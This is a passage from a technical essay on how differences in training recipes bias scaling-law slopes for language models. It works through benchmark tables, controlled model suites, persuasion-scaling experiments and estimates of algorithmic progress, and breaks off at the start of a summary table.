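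For example, suppose a tenfold increase in size adds 1 unit of ability, and the better recipes used for larger models add another 0.4. Two benchmarks on which a unit of ability is worth 20 and 10 points will have slopes of 28 and 14 points per tenfold increase. A latent regression correctly attributes both slopes to the same gain in ability, but it estimates that gain at 1.4 units instead of the 1 unit due to size.

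### Testing for a shared slope

The methods with shared slopes assume that increasing parameters tenfold adds the same amount of ability in every family. They also assume that any hidden feature of a recipe helps all members of a family equally. Distilling only a family's small models, for example, breaks the second assumption.

We can test these assumptions on a single benchmark without choosing a curve to relate ability to scores. If the benchmark measures one ability, two models with the same score have the same ability. If two families also share a slope, the model sizes they need to reach the same score should differ by a constant factor. For example, if a 4-billion-parameter model from one family matches a 1-billion-parameter model from another, a 40-billion-parameter model from the first should match a 10-billion-parameter model from the second.

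The table applies this test to the Qwen Team's MMLU-Pro scores for base models. The third column is the size at which Qwen3 would reach the same score, interpolated linearly between neighbouring Qwen3 models on a logarithmic size axis.

| Model | Score | Equivalent Qwen3 size (billions) | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.2% | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44.9% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.9% | 5.2 | 5.2 |
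| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.5% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.0% | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.1% | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58.1% | 9.6 | 7.5 |

The ratio for Gemma 3 is roughly constant, as expected if the slope were shared. For Qwen2.5 it quadruples, so Qwen2.5 gains less from size than Qwen3 does on this test. An analyst who saw only the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and assumed Qwen3's slope would predict about 62 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model, which is 7 points too high.

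Even the Gemma 3 result is ambiguous. The larger Gemma 3 models were trained on more tokens than the smaller ones, which should have helped them catch up with Qwen3, but the ratio did not fall. Either the extra tokens made little difference or something else offset their effect. For instance, distillation may have helped the small Gemma models more than the large ones.

Analysts can also use held-out predictions as a test if they keep the sign of each error. Maia Polo and colleagues average the absolute errors, which makes it impossible to distinguish random scatter from predictions that are too high for some families and too low for others. If predictions for large models were consistently too high in families with distilled small models, the shared slope would be a likely cause.

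The most direct test is to let slopes vary by family, with random slopes to keep the estimates stable, and see whether predictions improve. Cai and colleagues leave this for future work. The test would need several well-spaced sizes from each of many families, but their dataset has fewer than two models per family on average.

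## Measuring the recipe, equalising it, or training controlled suites

Family intercepts and latent abilities cannot correct for a developer that trains its large models differently from its small ones. Correcting for this requires information about the training itself. An analyst can collect what developers have published about their recipes, give finished models the same further training, or use suites of models designed to vary in size and as little else as possible.

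### Recording the recipe

Liu and colleagues catalogued 92 base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, released between 2019 and 2024. They took architectural details such as layer count and network width from papers, blog posts and configuration files. For the training data, they recorded the token count, the share of English text, and the shares from the web, code, books, reference works and academic papers.

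Many developers do not publish those shares. Liu and colleagues therefore had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt, since a model with nothing to respond to should produce text that resembles its training data. A second language model then sorted the texts by type. In a check against known training data, the share of web-like text correlated at 0.92 with the actual share of web data.

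They then used decision trees to predict each model's benchmark scores. One version used only the number of parameters and training tokens. The other added recipe features one at a time, as long as each one reduced the error on held-out models. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the benchmarks. MMLU is the older version of MMLU-Pro, with four answer options per question.

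| Benchmark | Task | Guessing the median score | Size and tokens, log-linear formula | Size and tokens, trees | Trees with recipe features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada | Predicting the last word of a passage | 16.9 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HellaSwag | Completing everyday scenes | 12.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 15.7 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 11.8 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
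| MMLU | Knowledge across many subjects | 12.3 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The recipe features reduced the error by 3 to 28 per cent across all the benchmarks. On MMLU, size and tokens removed about two thirds of the error, and the recipe features removed only another half a point.

This comparison probably understates the importance of the recipe. Models in the same family often share a token count, so trees that use size and token count can partly separate models by family, and the models used for fitting often include others from the held-out model's family. On MMLU, the trees' error is less than half that of a log-linear formula that uses the same two inputs. Some of that improvement comes from fitting curved relationships, but some may come from separating families.

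The share of code in the training data was one of the most influential features after size and tokens. The trees predicted higher HumanEval scores but lower language-test scores for models with more than 20 to 25 per cent code. A share of 15 to 25 per cent seemed to balance the two. Models that wrote more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Architectural details, such as the type of normalisation between layers, mattered little.

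Liu and colleagues measured influence with a Shapley decomposition of each prediction. The Shapley values describe how the trees use a feature, which can differ from the feature's effect on a model. For example, if developers who use a lot of code also filter their web pages carefully, the benefit of filtering may appear as a benefit of code. Liu and colleagues accept that causal claims need experiments, and they ran a few with 460-million-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens each. The results largely agreed with the predictions about code but agreed less well for web text, where a model trained on 50 per cent web data had a slightly lower loss on TruthfulQA than one trained on 30 per cent. All these runs used one model size, so they cannot show whether the best share of code changes as models grow.

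Better predictions also do not necessarily mean a less biased slope, because a feature unrelated to size can greatly improve predictions and leave the slope unchanged. Liu and colleagues report prediction errors but no size slope adjusted for the recipe. If their data are used to estimate one, holding fixed the features taken from a model's own writing could remove part of the effect of size, because size affects what a model writes. The catalogue also lacks most optimisation details and has few models above 50 billion parameters, and decision trees cannot extrapolate beyond the sizes they were fitted to.

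### Giving every model the same task training

Some parts of a recipe are almost impossible to record. One is how much a developer prepared its model for the kind of task in a benchmark, which Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A developer might include multiple-choice questions in the pretraining data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. This differs from training on the test questions themselves, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard it as legitimate. But developers do it to different degrees, and most do not publish their pretraining data.

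Their solution is to give every model the same preparation before the test. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted

accuracy = guess rate + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new

where C is training compute and c is the point below which models only guess. The variable "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the lead of newer models at the same compute. They then fine-tuned every model on the same data and fitted the regression again. For MMLU, the data were about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they were about 600,000 mathematics problems.

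| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of newer models before the shared training | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Lead after it | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Share of variation the regression explains, before | 94% | 90% |
| Share after | 99% | 96% |

Neither of the remaining leads is statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the training than newer ones, as one would expect if the newer models had already received similar training.

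Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each on the task data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the lead newer models have over older ones. When both groups then received the full task training, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each test.

The other experiment changed the format of the questions. On HellaSwag and ARC, a school science test, a model's answer is normally the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had almost no lead in this format. When the same questions appeared as multiple choice with the options listed, newer models led by 11.4 points on HellaSwag and 12.0 on ARC. Fine-tuning on the MMLU training questions reduced these leads to 0.9 and 1.4. The newer models were therefore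 better at answering multiple-choice questions, and memorised test answers are an unlikely explanation for their lead.

The omitted-variable formula shows how this could affect a scaling slope. If the share of newer models in a dataset rises by 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, a regression of GSM8K scores on compute that ignores the date would overestimate the slope by 0.2 × 19.1, or 3.8 points per tenfold increase. After the shared training, the error would be only 0.1 points.

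Giving models the same task training can also reveal an effect of size that was hidden because their scores were at chance. Without it, Pythia, a family released by the research group EleutherAI in 2023, scores no better than chance on MMLU at any size, so its measured slope is about zero. After the training, Pythia follows nearly the same trend as Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5. For the older models as a group, training on 64,000 examples lowered the compute at which MMLU scores rise above chance from 1.3 × 10^22 operations to 5.6 × 10^20.

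The adjusted slope, unlike the raw one, describes how well models of different sizes perform after the same preparation. To predict published scores, a forecaster must also predict how much task training developers will do. Intensive training on one type of task could also hide differences in data quality that matter for other tasks. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not show whether Qwen3's lead of about 10 points over Qwen2.5 on MMLU-Pro would also disappear. A modest set of examples may not be enough to match a model that has had extensive reinforcement learning. The method also requires access to a model's parameters, which rules out most closed models.

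### Giving every model the same chat training

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, equalised post-training and compared the resulting slope with that of models tuned by their developers. Nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom took part, and most discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to change their opinion. The outcome is the difference in final agreement, in percentage points, between these participants and a control group.

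Hackenburg and colleagues used 17 base models in their experiments. They fine-tuned most of the open ones on the same 100,000 conversations and used the rest, including several versions of OpenAI's GPT models, as their developers had tuned them.

| Models | Gain in persuasion per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same chat training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Tuned by developers | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |
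| All models | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |

An analyst with only the developer-tuned models would have found no reliable evidence that scale makes models more persuasive. The difference between the first two slopes is statistically significant, but its interval is wide, from 0.13 to 2.76 points.

Post-training also had a large effect. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which Hackenburg and colleagues treat as the same size. At the pooled slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain that large would require about 160 times as much compute (10^(3.5 / 1.59)). If large and small models differ by post-training updates like this one, a slope fitted to a handful of them can be much too steep or much too shallow.

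The flatter slope for developer-tuned models may have other causes, however. Training them took between 1.3 × 10^24 and about 4.6 × 10^26 operations, compared with 7 × 10^21 to 3.6 × 10^25 for the models with the same chat training. If persuasion levels off among the largest models, the developer-tuned slope would be flatter even with identical tuning. An earlier experiment gives some reason to expect this levelling off. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested written messages from 24 models and found sharply diminishing returns to size. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from being coherent and staying on topic, which can improve only up to a limit.

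Errors in the compute figures would also flatten the slope. The 2025 study puts GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10^26 operations by multiplying an estimate for GPT-4 by ten, based on claims by industry insiders. Mertens and colleagues used an estimate 19 times higher for the same model.

The models in this group share the same chat training but differ in pretraining. The smallest are from the Qwen1.5 family, which Alibaba trained on 2.4 to 4 trillion tokens, and the largest is a Llama 3 model that Meta trained on 15 trillion. Measuring scale by compute accounts for the extra tokens but not for any difference in data quality. The slope of 1.83 is therefore unaffected by differences in chat tuning but may still partly reflect differences between Alibaba's and Meta's data.

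### How far families share a slope

Only a family trained from the start as an experiment can rule out differences in pretraining. Since few such families exist, it matters whether one family's slope also applies to others. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected training losses for 485 models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws of the form

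L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training tokens. The other two terms are the losses due to limited model size and limited data.

All five coefficients often differ greatly between families, but the families may still scale similarly, because a larger A can offset a larger α over the range of sizes in the data. Choshen and colleagues found that A and α rise together across families, as do B and β.

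They tested the similarity more directly by borrowing A and α from an earlier study and fitting only the remaining coefficients to each new family. In the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family, checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter one with an error below 1 per cent. The method did much worse on Meta's OPT family. Predictions for its 175-billion-parameter model were wrong by 37 per cent when they started from the 8.7-billion-parameter model, 25 per cent from 13 billion and 15 per cent from 30 billion. Simply assuming that a large model will be no better than the best small one in its family gives an average error of about 18 per cent. A borrowed slope that works well over a modest increase in size can therefore fail over a large one, and the latent-ability models that give all families the same slope may have the same problem.

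Random variation limits what can be learned from any single model family. Choshen and colleagues report that starting training from different random parameter values can change the loss by up to 4 per cent. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, doubling a model's size reduces the loss by 5 per cent, so one unlucky run could hide most of the gain from doubling. Choshen and colleagues recommend fitting a scaling law to at least five models, preferably of different sizes, and including checkpoints saved during training. They also advise leaving checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens of each run out of the fit. In the OPT and Pythia families, this cut some errors from over 15 per cent to between 4 and 10 per cent.

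Training mistakes can affect a model's results even more than random variation. Pythia's developers corrected inconsistencies in their code and released a second version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the losses of the two versions differ by 40 per cent. Some models on leaderboards must have been trained with similar mistakes that nobody has found.

### What a controlled suite can separate

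Pythia is still a standard example of a controlled suite. All its models use one tokenizer and see the same data in the same order, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports 154 public checkpoints for each. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that every size trained on the same dataset of 300 billion tokens. It also describes an extension called PolyPythias, which provides ten versions with different random seeds for each of the five smallest sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Researchers can therefore measure random variation directly at those sizes.

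The Marin project released Delphi, one of the newest open suites, in 2026. It has 88 runs with one recipe. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes them as models with the Qwen3 architecture trained on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. Farseer (2025) has about 1,000 models on a grid of sizes and token counts. Kricheli and colleagues have also released their models, but the largest has only 77 million parameters.

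Combining suites would again confound model size with training recipe. *Learning to Read Out* uses the OLMo-2 family as a separate check on its Pythia results, because OLMo-2 has a different architecture, tokenizer, dataset, optimiser and training schedule.

The suites also differ in how the amount of training text varies with model size, which determines which effect of size they can measure.

| Suite | Training text | Effect its finished models can estimate |
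|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 300 billion tokens at every size | Fixed-data effect, for that amount of text |
| DataDecide (2025) | 100 tokens per parameter | Proportional-data effect |
| OLMo ladder (2025) | 20, 40, 100 or 200 tokens per parameter | Proportional-data effect, and the fixed-data effect less precisely |
| Delphi | Varies between models with the same compute | Both |
| Farseer | Many token counts for each size | Both |

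The scaling law shows why a suite with a single ratio, such as DataDecide, cannot separate size from data. With k tokens per parameter, it becomes

L = E + A / N^α + (B / k^β) / N^β

When α and β are equal, the last two terms merge into a single term, (A + B / k^α) / N^α. The runs then determine A + B / k^α, but not A and B separately.

Suppose both exponents are 0.3, so that a tenfold increase in parameters or tokens halves the corresponding loss term. For a 1-billion-parameter model, limited size might add 0.8 to the loss and limited data 0.3, or size might add 0.4 and data 0.7. The avoidable loss is 1.1 in both cases. Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold halves it to 0.55 in either case, so the two cases look the same in every run at this ratio of tokens to parameters. But increasing only the parameters tenfold reduces the loss by 0.4 in the first case and by 0.2 in the second.

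Real exponents are close but not equal. A well-known estimate by DeepMind researchers is 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. A suite with a single ratio of data to size could therefore separate the two terms in principle, but only with extremely precise measurements. For the model sizes that Kricheli and colleagues used, the confidence interval for A alone is about 10,000 times as wide as the interval for the combined coefficient.

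The choice of training runs can also change the recommended model size. Kricheli and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia text, both at 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter and on a grid of sizes and token counts. In one pair of fits, the fixed ratios implied that a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 2.3 times larger, while the grid implied 4.8 times. The grid's fit is not fully trustworthy either, because it put the unavoidable loss E at zero, the lowest value allowed.

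For a better suite, they recommend training at two widely separated ratios of tokens to parameters, with half the runs at each and model sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. By their general test, 20 runs split between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter are enough to separate the effects. Splitting them between 20 and 100 fails that test, although a more exact calculation for their particular model sizes gives an acceptable result. DataDecide and the OLMo ladder both fail the general test.

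The evidence for this advice is much weaker for larger models. Kricheli and colleagues also compared subsets of runs from five public releases, which together contain 984 fully trained models. Scattered combinations of size and tokens predicted held-out losses better than the same number of runs at a few fixed ratios in only 47 per cent of comparisons. This suggests that scattering the runs is not always worth the trouble, but it does not justify using a single ratio, because the fixed-ratio subsets each had several.

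Compute limits leave gaps even in a carefully planned grid. *Skaling* (2026) describes an internal set of 125 runs with 14 model sizes, from 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters, and up to 16 token counts per size. A cap on compute per run meant that the smallest models cover all 16 token counts and the largest has only one. At the top of the range, separating the effect of size from that of data therefore depends on the formula fitted to the smaller models.

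### From small runs to commercial models

Most controlled experiments are small. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveys 51 papers on scaling laws, only 13 of which trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. It finds no consensus on how far beyond the training data a scaling law remains accurate.

When the recipe is constant, extrapolation can remain accurate far beyond the fitted runs. *Meta Models* (2026) tests several prediction methods on Delphi. It uses 81 runs of at most 3 × 10^20 operations to predict seven larger runs, the largest of which used 333 times as much compute. The Delphi team's own earlier forecast missed the final losses by an average of 0.018, while the standard formula with separate terms for size and data missed by 0.149, about eight times as much. The runs shared a recipe, so confounding between recipe and size does not explain the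 difference. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar success over a shorter range, using models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model throughout its training with an error below 0.5 per cent.

Both tests predicted a larger model trained by the same rules. Commercial developers also change the rules as they scale up, sometimes for good reason. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best data mixture depends on model size. A mixture calculated for 700 million parameters and 16 billion tokens gave better results at that scale than the best mixture for 200 million parameters and 8 billion tokens. A suite that uses one mixture at every size may therefore suit some of its models better than others. If the mixture suits the small models, the suite will understate the gain from training a larger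 model on its own best mixture.

Keeping a training setting constant across model sizes can still favour large or small models. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size faster than training data, but DeepMind researchers later found that the two should grow about equally. Li and colleagues describe a replication that traced the disagreement to the method of counting parameters and to training settings, including the learning-rate schedule and the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. A warm-up of fixed length takes up a larger share of a short run than of a long one, so it can handicap small models when their runs are shorter.

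Commercial models such as Qwen3 are also trained on far more text for their size than the models in most suites. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) studies such heavily trained models, which required training additional ones because the existing checkpoints stayed too close to the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Its largest model has 901 million parameters.

Controlled suites also differ in post-training from the models forecasters care about. Most suites consist of base models, and most of these studies measure loss, while forecasters usually want the test scores of tuned models. Giving every model in a suite the same post-training would equalise both pretraining and post-training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this on a small scale by giving the Pythia models the same task training. However, the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and took about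 2 × 10^22 operations to train, while Llama 3 405B took roughly 1,700 times as many.

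## What a biased slope does to forecasts

The models in controlled suites are much smaller than the largest commercial models, so forecasters will keep using slopes fitted to public models. Many of them only want to predict the score of the next released model, and for that purpose confounding arguably does not matter. If developers keep pairing larger models with better recipes, a slope that includes the benefit of those recipes should predict better than one that removes it.

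### When the pooled slope predicts better

The toy case partly supports this objection. Its pooled slope was 21 points per tenfold increase in size, while the true slope was 15. Its largest model, which had 100 billion parameters and used the newer recipe, scored 72. If a developer releases a model with 1 trillion parameters, the pooled line predicts a score of 93, while adding 15 points to the largest model's 72 gives 87.

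| What the developer does | Actual score | Error of the pooled line | Error of the within-family slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduces another recipe worth 12 points | 99 | 6 too low | 12 too low |
| Keeps the current recipe | 87 | 6 too high | none |

The pooled slope gives the better forecast if recipes keep improving with model size as they did before, and the worse one if they stop. Past scores are the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't use them to determine which to expect.

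Recipes can also improve faster than before. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one capability scale for 179 models. A line fitted to the best models up to September 2024 slightly underestimates the capability of the following year's best models. Every model that advanced the frontier after the cutoff was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The researchers chose this cutoff to make the forecast look as bad as possible, so the small error is fairly reassuring. They also estimate that the pace of improvement nearly doubled in April 2024, but their method falsely detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none.

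A slowdown in compute growth is a harder case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. Suppose the best models' scores meanwhile rise by 1 unit of log-odds a year. The table splits that gain using three of the slopes that Mertens and colleagues estimated, on the assumption that recipes keep improving at the same pace whatever happens to compute. Halving the growth rate means slowing from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year.

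| Slope per tenfold compute | Yearly gain due to compute | Total gain if compute growth halves | Total gain if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.467 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 0.789 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 1.096 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.23 |

While compute keeps growing fivefold, all three slopes give the same forecast, so a forecaster with a badly biased slope would not notice the error. Once compute stops growing, the forecasts differ by a factor of nearly three.

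Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, forecast the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. They make a different assumption about recipes. They assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute, so algorithmic progress slows in step with compute growth. Halving compute growth then halves all progress. The scaling slope cancels out, so the forecast needs only the ratio of past growth rates.

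Under this assumption, the objection still holds in a slowdown, because better recipes come with more compute. Using OpenAI's projected spending, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that agents will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. But the assumption rules out rapid algorithmic progress from more research labour alone, including the labour of AI systems. With such progress, the delays could be much shorter.

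A government that limits compute needs to estimate what developers could still achieve under the limit. They would keep their existing recipes, so a slope that attributes the gains from those recipes to compute exaggerates what the limit would prevent. The government also needs to know how fast efficiency will improve afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of about threefold a year, and concludes that monitors must either cover a growing amount of compute or cover a lot from the start. At threefold a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 27-fold in three years. At tenfold a year it falls 1,000-fold, so a threshold based on the threefold rate would by then be 37 times too high.

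### Testing a boundary on later models

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested, without trying to remove confounding, how long a relation between compute and scores lasts. They asked what score a developer could expect from a given amount of pretraining compute, using the post-training methods of the time. They used about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and tested another 2,400 models with the leaderboard's procedure. They assigned each fine-tune the pretraining compute of its base model.

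For each benchmark they fitted an S-shaped boundary,

q(z) = y_0 + L / (1 + exp(−(a + βz)))

where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute. They chose the curve so that about 98 per cent of models at each level of compute score below it. The fitting procedure does this by penalising a model that lies one point above the curve 49 times as heavily as a model one point below.

Zhang and colleagues avoided fitting the highest scores because the maximum tends to rise with the number of attempts and a single odd model can determine it. For example, one fine-tune of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scores 83 per cent on BBH, while the next-best model with the same base scores 36 per cent.

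They divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others lasting three months each. They fitted the boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next, which gave three tests per benchmark. The table shows the estimated boundary at 10^24 operations and how well the boundaries fit the following period.

| Benchmark | Boundary at 10^24 operations | Result on later models |
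|---|---|---|
| BBH | 70.0% | Coverage within 2 percentage points of the target |
| GPQA | 42.4% | Coverage within 2 percentage points of the target |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | Coverage within 2 percentage points of the target |
| MuSR | 53.5% | Coverage within 2 percentage points of the target |
| IFEval | 82.8% | Somewhat too many models above the boundary in the first test |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% | Too many models above the boundary, most clearly in the first test |

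Coverage is the share of later models below the boundary, and the target is 98 per cent. Coverage can't exceed the target by more than 2 points, however high the boundary is, so the 2-point tolerance can only catch a boundary that is too low. It still allows 4 per cent of models to score above the boundary, twice the intended share. The curve's coverage error averaged 2.2 points across all benchmarks and tests, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. This modest advantage is weak evidence that the slope is right.

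Each test also covered only the range of compute found in both periods. The results therefore support using the boundary to forecast a few months ahead for models of familiar sizes, but they do not show that it holds for larger ones.

The 2,400 additional models, which include the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, extend the test period, with some released as late as March 2026. On most benchmarks, their best scores still fell below the leaderboard boundary. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, where the boundary rose mostly at the high-compute end. Better recipes had raised the scores of large models more than those of small ones, which changed the boundary's slope as well as its level.

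Zhang and colleagues measured this change with a second regression, which uses parameter count instead of compute and lets the effect of size differ between early and late models. The size coefficient is the change in the log-odds of the boundary score for each one-unit increase in log size.

| Benchmark | Size coefficient, early | Size coefficient, late | Boundary at 13 billion parameters, early | Boundary at 13 billion parameters, late |
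|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.00 | 0.47 | 15% | 52% |

Floor effects probably explain some of the increase in the coefficients, because the early boundary for MMLU-Pro is only 5 points above guessing. But a forecaster using the early coefficient for MATH Level 5 would have missed both the higher level and the steeper slope.

Zhang and colleagues recognise that a new kind of recipe could raise the boundary. If too many later models score above it, the analyst should fit it again. Their sampling method recovers nearly the same boundary with about a fifth of the testing budget. However, this check detects a change in recipes only after developers have released the models, when the change has already made the earlier forecast inaccurate.

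### Dividing progress between compute and better methods

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that remains after they subtract the effect of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that inputs do not explain. Researchers use the scaling slope to calculate the effect of compute, so any error in the slope becomes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

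Mertens and colleagues estimate shared progress of 0.692 in log-odds between their first and last periods, which are about 20 months apart. Using different slopes to convert that figure to a compute multiplier gives very different rates of progress.

| Slope | Sample that produced the slope | Efficiency gain over the whole interval | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.467 | Major developers, larger models | 30-fold | 8-fold |
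| 0.789 | All 809 models | 7.5-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 1.096 | Major developers, smaller models | 4-fold | 2.4-fold |

This illustration holds the period effect fixed at 0.692. In a regression, changing the slope would usually change the period effect too. If compute rose between the periods, a flatter slope means compute explains less of the improvement and better methods explain more. Mertens and colleagues estimate a period effect of 0.799 for the larger models and 0.257 for the smaller ones, which gives efficiency gains of 51-fold and 1.7-fold. The 0.257 has a standard error of 0.468, so the 1.7-fold figure in particular is very uncertain, but the example shows that holding the period effect fixed can understate how much the slope matters.

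### Why size and date are hard to separate

An influential earlier estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected the losses of 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 on standard text datasets. They then fitted the usual formula for loss, with separate terms for parameters and training data, and assumed that each year made every parameter and token more valuable by a constant factor. By their estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, their results imply a 22,000-fold gain, while compute grew about a million-fold. They attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to compute.

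Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warn that developers introduced better algorithms and larger models at the same time, which makes the two hard to disentangle. Suppose that

score = a + b × log10(C) + s × t

where C is compute, t is the date in years and s is the yearly gain from better methods. If log10(C) rises by exactly r each year, the data determine only the total yearly gain, b × r + s. For example, if compute quadruples each year, r is 0.6. A total gain of 1 unit a year could mean b = 1 and s = 0.4, or b = 0.5 and s = 0.7. Both fit every score equally well, but the first implies that efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year and the second 25-fold.

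Some models, such as small recent ones, depart from the trend, which allows a regression to separate b from s. But those models may be small because of their recipes. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 regression assumes that all developers in the same year have equally good algorithms. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the regression attributes part of their advantage to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If good algorithms let developers use less data, it overestimates progress. Whitfill proves this for a simplified case under mild conditions. In a simulation with true progress of 45 per cent a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and algorithm quality gives an estimate of 16.5 per cent, and a correlation of −0.5 gives 93 per cent.

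Whitfill also compares the exponent for data, which is about 0.37 in controlled experiments and about 0.04 in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate. The difference suggests that they overstated progress by a factor of nine. He calls this a first-pass argument, and nine is probably too high. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues generally left out the constant for unavoidable loss, which the formula from the controlled experiments includes, because they could not estimate it well from their data. A curve without the constant needs a smaller exponent to fit the same losses. Kaplan and colleagues' formula also lacks the constant, and its exponent for data is 0.095.

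### Later estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by estimating the slope within model families. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, then measured how far the best models from all developers rose above a line with that slope. With the average slope, they estimate that efficiency improves about 6-fold a year. With the slope of a single generation, the estimate is 5-fold for the first Llama family, 4-fold for Llama 2 and 20-fold for Llama 3.1.

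They could not explain why Llama 3.1 had such a flat slope. Whitfill and colleagues offer a possible reason in their own study, which uses the same family: Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, so additional compute went only into more parameters. The slope therefore leaves out the gain from additional text, which most developers would also use if they had more compute. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Meta also trained every size of Llama 2 on the same amount of text. Whitfill and colleagues adjust for the imbalance and estimate progress at 3.5-fold a year from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

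In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) traced most efficiency gains to innovations whose value grows with compute. They trained small Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain comes from the switch to Transformers and the later correction of how developers divide compute between parameters and data.

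These results suggest that algorithmic progress has no single rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models gains about 63 per cent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, while its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. A limit on compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress, because developers could not reach the scales at which some innovations improve efficiency. However, the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation.

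In February 2026, Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He calls Whitfill's criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 paper. He also suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better data, including text generated by larger models, whose training compute the estimates leave out. His best guess is that progress, including post-training, is 10-fold a year.

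| Estimate | Source of the scaling slope | Efficiency gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 models, fitted together with date | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
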